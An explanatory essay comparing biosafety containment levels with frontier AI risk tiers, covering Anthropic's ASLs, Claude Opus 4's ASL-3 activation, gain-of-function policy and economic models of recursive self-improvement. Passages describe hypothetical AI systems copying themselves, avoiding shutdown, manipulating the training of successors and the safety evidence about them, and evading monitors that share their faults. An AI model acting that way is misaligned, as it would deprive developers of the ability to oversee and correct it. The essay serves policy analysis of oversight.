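# Risk tiers for AI systems whose capabilities may compound through self-improvement

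## Biological containment levels and the AI tiers modelled on them

A risk tier is a level of assessed danger at which an AI developer requires a particular set of safeguards. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving someone real help in making a biological weapon. A model that shows such an ability moves up a tier, and the company must then protect it better against theft and misuse. Anthropic published its tier policy in September 2023, before the other major AI companies, and modelled it on the four biosafety levels (BSLs) that microbiology laboratories use to classify their work.

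Any system of tiers depends on people being able to assess a hazard before it changes. That is usually a fair assumption for a well-studied bacterium in a freezer, but a weaker one for AI systems that help build their own successors, because their help may speed up the progress that the tiers have to keep pace with.

### What the four biosafety levels require

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the standard American manual on laboratory biosafety, which first appeared in 1984. In the foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the editors call the manual advisory but recognise that some people use it as a regulation.

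A biosafety level is a set of laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features. The fifth edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL)* (2007) separates the levels by how readily an agent infects people, how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads, and what kind of work the laboratory does with it.

BSL-1 suits work with well-understood organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. UMass Lowell's *Biosafety Level 1 (BSL-1)* gives the K-12 strain of *E. coli* as its example. Staff can work on an open bench, and the basic rules forbid eating, drinking and pipetting by mouth, and require proper labels.

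BSL-2 covers moderately hazardous microbes, such as the University of Richmond's example, *Staphylococcus aureus*. The laboratory restricts access while work is under way. According to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, any procedure that might create splashes or an infectious aerosol (a mist of particles people can inhale) must take place inside a biological safety cabinet or other physical containment.

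BSL-3 covers agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Two sets of doors separate the laboratory from the corridor, air flows inward, and the ventilation does not recirculate exhaust air. Staff need specific training in handling lethal agents.

BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease and have no vaccine or therapy. Florida State University's *BSL-4* names the Marburg virus as one. Under the fifth edition's table, which North Dakota State University reproduces, staff must change clothes before entering, shower on leaving and decontaminate everything that goes out. They work in a separate building or an isolated zone, and either handle the agent in a sealed cabinet or wear a full-body suit with its own air supply. A close relative of a BSL-4 agent also stays at BSL-4 until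 there are enough data to justify a lower level.

### How a laboratory assigns a level

Biosafety levels (BSLs) apply to activities and projects, according to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a US government guide, although people often speak of "a BSL-3 pathogen". The agent has a risk group, also numbered from 1 to 4, which reflects how infectious and harmful it is and whether prevention or treatment exists. The trade magazine Lab Manager describes the risk group as an input to a risk assessment and says it does not by itself dictate how the work is done. The two numbers usually match but can differ when a procedure is unusually risky, although NIH requires BSL-4 for all work with agents in risk group 4.

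The recommended containment level for a bacterium can depend on how much of it there is and how it is handled. For the anthrax bacterium, CDC's *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* recommends BSL-2 for starting a culture from a patient's sample, and BSL-3 for production quantities, high concentrations, suspicious powders or any activity likely to release spores into the air.

Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* has the university's laboratories first identify the hazards of the agent (routes of transmission, infectious dose, host range, genetic characteristics) and then those of the procedure (aerosols, sharps, animals, large volumes). They then choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions. Afterwards, they check that staff are proficient and the equipment is sound, and they revisit the assessment regularly. Published agent statements are only a starting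 point for the assessment. CDC warns that they cannot fully account for the size of a sample, a change in virulence or new resistance to drugs.

### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic described as "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels. The ASLs covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

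ASL-1 covered models that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as one that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable for those abilities to matter in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, in this tier. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and committed to defining it before training any ASL-3 model.

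Each level had two sets of measures. Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely possessing a model, above all the theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can copy and run). Deployment measures dealt with the danger of people using the model. The measures were cumulative, so an ASL-3 model also needed everything required at ASL-2.

An ASL is a set of safeguards, just as a BSL is a set of laboratory measures, and "an ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model whose abilities call for ASL-3 safeguards. However, the trigger for an ASL is closer to a risk group. Anthropic meant ASL-3 to track a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not its safety training stops it from using them, because a thief could remove that training cheaply. A model therefore counted as ASL-3 if extra training and tooling worth less than 1% of its original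 training cost would bring out the dangerous ability. An owner's intention to use a model for something harmless does not lower its level, whereas the level for anthrax can change with the procedure.

Anthropic itself pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist today, while the higher ASLs deal with systems that nobody has built. The analogy may also fail when the hazard changes while people are working on it.

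### The common form of tiered frameworks

In remarks for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, with first suggesting such policies. Anthropic also described each ASL as having an "if-then" structure, which most later frameworks share.

A threat model describes who might cause what harm and how. For misuse, Anthropic planned to specify the actors, their goals, the type of attack and its likely consequences. From the threat model, the developer derives a capability threshold, which is the ability or observed effect that moves a model into a higher tier because it would raise the risk past an acceptable point. An evaluation tests for measurable signs of that ability. The developer commits to having the required safeguard in place once a model crosses the threshold.

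The 2023 policy gave a fairly concrete example for autonomy, where the worry was a model that could copy itself, gather money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. Anthropic listed five placeholder computer tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as altering an open-source language model so that it misbehaves on a particular question. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, on the reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate without much trouble. Passing half the tasks triggered the ASL-3 response. Anthropic would activate the containment measures and continue training if they were ready, and otherwise pause and investigate. If the model had already passed the real danger point, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

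Tests take time, and a model keeps improving as it trains, so Anthropic built in a safety buffer between a model judged safe under its current tier and the next threshold. It measured this buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, and to set the warning level at one-sixth of the true threshold. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, its effective compute would have quadrupled by the next, leaving it below the threshold by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

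That arithmetic depends on the accuracy of the sixfold estimate. In a review of the policy's first year, dated October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk minimal while capabilities rose smoothly with scale. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

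OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar tiers with different names. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with such a capability. A Critical capability could open new routes, and OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. Both companies set levels separately for each area of risk, so a model can reach a higher level for cyberattacks than for biology. Both also have levels for AI that speeds up AI research.

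### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025, but it had begun preparing them earlier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but the company expected that near-future models might.

The capability threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy then in force, a model needed the ASL-3 standard if it reached that threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below it. Claude Opus 4 met the second condition. When Anthropic announced the release, it said it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required ASL-3, but it applied the safeguards anyway. BSL-4 has a very similar rule for poorly understood relatives of a dangerous virus.

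Accounts of the episode sometimes make it sound more definite than Anthropic did. *TIME* briefly published an article before the announcement, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded from it that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build bioweapons. "Might be able to" is compatible with Anthropic's statement, but Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model crossed the threshold.

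In practice, ASL-3 changed which attackers the safeguards had to withstand. The ASL-2 standard involved training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 called for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers, whether they tried to misuse the model or steal it. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported an added filter and a limit on outbound network traffic. Because weights fill very large files, this limit makes it harder to steal a whole model unnoticed. Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, at ASL-2.

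On 14 May, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed its safeguard commitment by amending a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly. Anthropic called the revision minor, but employees with access are an obvious route to stolen weights. The timing also shows that a company that writes its own if-then commitment can change the required safeguards as the condition that triggers them approaches. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around published safety roadmaps and reports that quantify the risk from its models.

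### Why self-improvement is a different kind of hazard

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. Some writers use the term only for AI that designs its successor alone, while others also use it for a human research team whose AI tools keep getting better.

A model that assists with weapons creates one hazard, which the developer can target with safeguards such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The model's skill at biology does not by itself make the next model better at breaking into computers, but skill at AI research can. Research skill may harm nobody directly, yet it can shorten the time between models reaching the thresholds for biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and anything else on the list.

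Anthropic's 2023 guess at ASL-4 proposed one criterion that depended on the tier's other criteria. A model would meet it if its weights would give a malicious AI programme a massive boost, for instance by making the programme much more likely to produce systems that met the other ASL-4 criteria within a given time. Anthropic also planned to define each level before training models of the level below, and faster research would leave less time to write those definitions.

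Much of this would happen out of public view through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for research, before or without public release. Safeguards that begin at release come too late for this use. The 2023 policy partly covered it. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic committed to log internal use, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the outside world. Such monitoring might catch a model that misbehaves, but it would not flag a model for doing its research well, even if that research brings the next threshold closer.

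Anthropic acknowledged in the same policy that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have it, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. This limit has led to interest in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 included an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. According to Anthropic, its policy by early 2026 required a case of this kind, covering the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals, once a model crossed a specified threshold for AI research ability.

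## Whether containment levels fit a hazard that can change during the work

The case for AI tiers modelled on biosafety levels is an argument from analogy. Laboratories handle dangerous microbes by matching their precautions to the hazard, and AI models also differ in how hazardous they are, so AI developers should match their precautions too. That only follows if AI resembles microbiology in the respects that make the levels work. There seem to be five:

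- People can classify the hazard before the work starts.
- They can contain the object and still get the benefit of it.
- The hazard stays roughly constant while people handle it.
- The object does not help to design its successor, or the tests that people apply to it.
- Somebody already knows which safeguards the top level needs.

All five hold less reliably for AI than for stored tuberculosis samples. But some are also unreliable in biology, and biologists have rules for those cases, so the failure of one does not by itself invalidate the analogy.

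### Classifying the hazard before the work starts

The NIH Guidelines are the US rules for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. According to training slides from the University of Oregon, a lead researcher proposing an experiment under them must make an initial decision about the containment it needs. The researcher starts from a published list that sorts known agents into risk groups.

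Nobody can publish a list of risk levels for AI models that do not exist yet, and a model's risk can remain unclear even after it is trained. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

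A defender of the analogy can reply that biologists also have to classify things they do not fully understand. Under the NIH Guidelines (2013), an agent missing from the lists does not automatically belong in risk group 1. Someone has to assess it from its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed agents. The rule is stricter for DNA from the most dangerous agents. According to a guide from UTHealth, a Texas health university, researchers moving DNA from a risk group 4 agent into a harmless microbe must work at biosafety level 4 until they have demonstrated that the fragment is totally and irreversibly defective. After that, they may work at level 2.

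Anthropic followed the same logic when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. A strict default can work for AI as long as the stricter level exists and the developer can afford it. But the biological default covers a narrow set of experiments, whereas a developer whose tests cannot rule out danger will have to apply the strict default to every new flagship model, so the tier will no longer distinguish between them.

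### Separating containment from use

A laboratory can study a pathogen inside a sealed cabinet and let only the findings out, whereas an AI model is worth very little unless people can use it. Inside an AI company, a model also becomes more useful as it gets more access to code, data and computers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.

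Some gene therapies and live vaccines also take altered organisms outside containment by deliberately putting them into people. NIH (2026) has drafted a policy to replace the Guidelines. The draft would require a research institution's biosafety committee to approve any trial that deliberately gives participants products capable of shedding, replicating or integrating.

A clinical trial is probably a better model for AI deployment than a BSL-3 laboratory. Developers can filter what the public does with a model, and they can restrict, review and monitor what it does inside the company. Like the controls in a clinical trial, these measures manage exposure while people use the model, although a trial has a list of participants, unlike a public chatbot. The analogy with biology still holds, but biosafety levels add little to it.

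### How biology handles a hazard that changes

A frozen vial of anthrax stays about equally dangerous from one day to the next, but a model in training becomes more capable by design, and a finished model can also improve as developers find better ways to use it. This has already led Anthropic to change its testing rules. According to its changelog, in October 2024 it replaced its sixfold safety buffer and its 1% allowance for drawing out hidden abilities with more general requirements, because it had found that such specific methods may become outdated as research advances.

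But microbes also change, sometimes because researchers deliberately change them, and US rules for that work cover what an experiment may produce.

Researchers working under the NIH Guidelines assess the agent, the procedure, and what any added gene does, such as whether its product is toxic. They should also consider a higher containment level for any strain known to be more hazardous than its natural parent. Lowering the level is harder because, as NIH notes, a biosafety committee currently needs NIH's approval before it does so for any project.

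A 2024 federal policy covered research that others could misuse and pathogens that researchers had made more capable of causing a pandemic. Its test was whether researchers could reasonably anticipate a dangerous result, but it still relied mainly on lists of agents and categories of experiment, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 called for a new policy and suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

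The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The new policy can apply to any biological agent. Research is dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions:

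1. It "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, giving it resistance to treatment, and re-creating an extinct agent.
2. It could result in significant negative consequences for society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

Federal agencies may not fund such research. They may fund a project that only has the potential to produce one of the outcomes if an independent review body first advises that the project falls outside the prohibited class. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

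The policy also covers changes during the work. Lead researchers must evaluate their projects continuously. If a project that has not been through the independent review turns out to have dangerous potential, they should halt it, complete a risk-benefit analysis and tell the funding agency. If any project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

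### Where the biological rules stand in late 2026

The new system is still incomplete. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. NIH said in a late July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects already flagged would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The wider suspension ends only when the agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The law firm Jones Day (2026) published an account of the policy on 17 November that mentions no agency guidance. The firm notes that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take further legislation.

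NIH also plans to replace the NIH Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft until 19 October. The draft would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so it cannot replace the current Guidelines before April 2027.

Even scientists who wanted stricter rules have doubts about classifying research by its expected result. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction to new US rules for high-risk pathogen research, says that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, warned that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Other scientists complained that the broad wording makes it hard to tell in advance whether an experiment breaks the rules.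 About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Biology can address a changing hazard with a test based on outcomes, which can catch new dangers that a list of pathogens misses. The list is easier to apply, though, because people disagree about the forecasts the test requires. According to Mondaq, whether a project is banned or reviewed depends on whether it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome or merely the potential for one.

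### An enhancement experiment beside a training run

In 2012, research groups led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published experiments on bird flu. They began with a virus that rarely passes between people and looked for changes that would let it spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson reads the 2026 policy as prohibiting experiments like these.

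Suppose an AI developer runs its best model under ASL-3 safeguards and gives that model most of the research work on its successor. The model proposes changes to the training method, writes the code, runs small trials and recommends what should go into the full training run. Staff approve the budget and read the summaries.

The flu project and the training run are both meant to produce something different from their starting material, so the starting material alone can't decide the tier. If it could, the flu project would start at BSL-3, with the extra precautions that NIH requires for the more dangerous influenza viruses, and the training run would start at ASL-3.

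The flu project aims to make the virus more transmissible, which is one of the seven outcomes. If the result could seriously harm society, the project therefore falls into the prohibited class before work begins, however likely it is to succeed. A laboratory with private money might still go ahead. It should then choose containment for the enhanced virus from the start, because nobody can say when the change will appear, and precautions added afterwards would be too late.

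The same test needs some adjustment for AI. Every developer of leading models seeks greater capability, so a ban on seeking it would cover almost every large training run. The test has to name narrower outcomes, such as reaching the threshold at which a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new biological weapons. The developer can then ask whether informed people would expect the new model to have a non-trivial chance of reaching that threshold. If so, the higher tier's safeguards against theft should be ready before the run starts, since a thief could copy the weights before testing is finished. Filters for public users can wait until release. If reaching the threshold is possible but highly unlikely, the run can start at ASL-3, with regular tests and a rule for when to stop.

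When the current model does the research, the higher tier is more likely to be the right one. Past progress came mostly from human-led research, so it is a weaker guide to how much more capable the next model will be, and the wider range of plausible results makes a bad one more likely. The current model also needs safeguards from the start, because it can now alter the code that trains its successor. The run should therefore start in the tier the current model needs as a researcher or the tier forecast for its successor, whichever is stricter.

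An AI developer can stop a training run at a saved checkpoint, and the model is inactive while it is stored. This is an advantage over a laboratory that works with viruses, which cannot recall a virus once it has escaped. But to stop in time, the developer needs tests that can detect the danger, and the model may have helped to write them.

### When the object helps to design its successor

A flu virus can evolve, but it cannot write the laboratory's protocol or evaluate the results. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used heavily at AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the training of later systems and the evidence about their safety. Once AI can automate research on a large scale, AI systems may also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Anthropic recommends that developers then consider carefully whether much of their key evidence is suspect.

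Biosafety levels have no equivalent of this problem. The 2026 biology policy does not ban purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. It covers proposals to build an organism designed on a computer, but generally not the design software.

For oversight, an AI model is better compared with the scientist than with the microbe. Oversight of biology does not rely on the word of the person who wants to run the experiment. Under the US Government policy, an expert committee at the institution examines projects with dangerous potential. The independent review body must have no conflicts of interest, and each year it may audit up to a quarter of the cases that researchers declared to be of no concern. An AI developer could likewise require evidence beyond a model's own assessment and give the final tests to people who designed them without using the model.

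This helps only up to a point. A scientist who hides a dangerous result risks losing federal funding for up to five years, and it is hard to see what would deter a model in the same way. There may also be too much work for people to check. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for problems, including bad behaviour by AI systems. But if the model doing the search shares the faults of the model it is checking, it could miss the problems those faults cause.

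### When nobody knows the safeguards for the top level

BSL-4 laboratories exist, and people know how to build more. But in a report that Anthropic cites, the research organisation RAND considers its top grade of security for AI model weights, Security Level 5, "currently not possible". That grade is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND expects that it will need help from national security agencies.

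Some biological hazards also lack an adequate safeguard, and the 2026 policy handles these by prohibition. It bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life and which could in theory threaten all life on Earth. A researcher cannot avoid the ban by offering a better laboratory, because the required risk mitigation plan must ensure that the prohibited research does not happen.

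The equivalent rule for AI would be to not train a model until adequate safeguards exist. Anthropic's earlier policy implied a similar commitment to pause, but version 3 dropped it, partly because competitors might continue anyway. A top tier with no known safeguards can still be a useful stopping point, but only if the developer is willing to stop there.

### Why Anthropic moved away from AI Safety Levels

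Anthropic now uses the term "AI Safety Levels" only for the protections around its existing models, according to Appendix B of version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. For future capabilities, it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". It prefers to set out what kind of argument a developer should make about the risk and which potential attackers the argument should address.

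Some models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a model could replace the few specialists able to develop new weapons, the argument also has to cover well-funded groups. Anthropic expects this to require roughly RAND's Security Level 4, but the right level depends on which attackers are plausible at the time.

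In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and a single number for the whole model doesn't show this.

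By February 2026, Anthropic had also concluded that its preset thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and had found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It could have defined ASL-4 and above to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old system gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause.

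Most of these reasons do not depend on self-improvement. Weak tests, expensive security and competition would cause problems for a tier system even if human researchers did all the work. The company giving these reasons also gains freedom from the change. An outsider can check whether a developer has installed the controls on a list, but deciding whether an argument is good enough takes judgment. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment and thinks third parties should ideally decide. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive, partly because they preferred honesty about the company's constraints to promises it would not keep.

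### What survives of the analogy

The principle of proportionate safeguards remains sound. Anthropic's recommendations still require stronger arguments for more dangerous abilities, and the failures above are no reason to guard a chess program as closely as a model that can design weapons.

Fixed classes set in advance work reasonably well for hazards that developers have already met. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help amateurs with known weapons, because it has built those protections and knows what they are for. A fixed class is also a sensible default when tests are inconclusive. For a model several generations away, a class is only as good as the forecast behind it, so fixed classes work badly, and they work even worse if today's models will do much of the building.

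Biologists have begun to doubt their own fixed risk groups for a similar reason. NIH requested comments on whether these groups are still a useful baseline for assessing risk, particularly when researchers are genetically modifying the agent.

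## When self-improvement compounds and when it slows

A tier meant for a model several generations away depends on a forecast of how soon those generations will arrive. AI that helps with research might speed it up once, after which the pace holds steady, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner. People use "recursive self-improvement" for both, though the two forecasts differ enormously.

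### Three things that share a name

Two researchers writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, noted that people who use the term disagree about speed as well as autonomy. Some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any feedback loop in which a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

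The name therefore covers at least three situations:

- Researchers use AI as a tool, for instance to write code. Their work gets easier, but the field may move no faster than before.
- AI raises the rate of progress, whether or not people still direct the work.
- AI plans and carries out the development of its successor without human direction. This is the "full" recursive self-improvement of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

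Dean Ball, a policy writer at OpenAI writing in his own name, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and execute the development of its successor on its own, which, as far as he knows, has never happened. Ball accepts the evidence that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but he suspects that people still specify most of those tasks, so he counts this as weak recursion. He opposes handing control of AI development to AI, but he doesn't think weak recursion justifies a ban on using AI to improve AI.

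Ball's distinction is useful for oversight, because a loop without people has nobody to notice when something goes wrong. It is less useful for timing. A developer building safeguards needs to know the pace of progress, whether people or AI systems direct the work. Weak recursion includes both a coding assistant that saves an engineer an hour and a research process that doubles its pace every few months, and Ball expects that it could bring faster progress than anyone has yet seen.

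Full autonomy does not guarantee acceleration either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. An "intelligence explosion" may therefore not happen, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it would unquestionably follow once a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. The paper asks about "self-sustaining acceleration", the strictest form of compounding, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

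### The standard growth model

Most of the mathematics comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power (or "compute"), A has doubled. Let E be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same team can achieve.

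A team of fixed size therefore slows down. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if effort keeps growing too, with λ times the growth rate of effort equal to β times the growth rate of efficiency. Each doubling of effort then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research, r.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software also lets models run on less compute, doubling A lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, but more time if r is below 1, even though AI does all the research.

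The table below uses β = 1 and a first doubling time of six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling (months) | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 | about 40 months |
| 1.0 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | about 23 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. The top and bottom rows differ by less than two months after the second doubling and by about 17 months after the fifth. Someone with only the first year of noisy data would struggle to tell which row it matched.

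If r stayed at 1.2 forever, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 46 months. Nobody expects this, since efficiency must have some upper limit, but the model may still describe the years before that limit starts to matter. How sharply the doubling times shrink also depends on β. With r at 1.2 but β at 0.5, five doublings would take about 26 months.

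Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the model really describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. It leaves out the possibility that each AI researcher also becomes cleverer, which could make growth faster. But researchers have no agreed scale for cleverness, and whether progress accelerates can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line by their Elo ratings. Measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. (Ord also uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point as λ/β, but the two numbers are otherwise equal only when β = 1.)

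### Estimates of r

Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

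Cunningham and colleagues use a lower value of r. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to one 2024 estimate, and so have the staff and experimental compute used to improve it. Equal growth rates give an r of 1, the boundary between compounding and slowing.

The estimate of r is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Other estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort tripled annually, those figures would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. The growth in effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than the economists assumed, r is lower for the same amount of progress.

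A more basic problem with all of these figures is that they come from a period when people did nearly all the research. A million copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than a million people with different training would, which would lower λ and therefore r.

Software needs an r above 1 to compound by itself, but AI can also help design chips and earn money to pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these wider loops and finds that growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. The simulation was calibrated to trends in AI progress, so its result depends on those trends continuing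 once AI does the work.

### Why a large productivity uplift can give a small speed-up

Before AI does all the research, it makes human researchers more productive. A developer may report that its staff get four times as much done, but its models will usually improve at much less than four times the old rate.

Suppose research needs two inputs, labour and compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. They also use a standard result from economics that, if a company spends its budget efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in that input. A 1% increase in labour would then raise research output by about a third of 1%. Quadrupling labour while compute stays the same would raise output by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

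Raising researchers' productivity speeds up projects less if extra thinking can't even partly make up for missing experiments. If a project needs four weeks of human work and eight weeks of experiments, and the two can't overlap, a fourfold productivity uplift cuts the human work to one week. The project then takes nine weeks instead of twelve, so the team completes a third more projects in the same time. No further uplift could bring the project below the eight weeks needed for experiments.

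The effect shrinks again because better software is only one source of progress. Developers have been using four to five times as much training compute each year. If software efficiency triples annually and training compute grows 4.5-fold, software accounts for roughly 42% of the growth in effective compute (measured in doublings). A fourfold productivity uplift that makes software progress 1.6 times faster would then make overall progress only about 25% faster, and duplicated effort could reduce this further.

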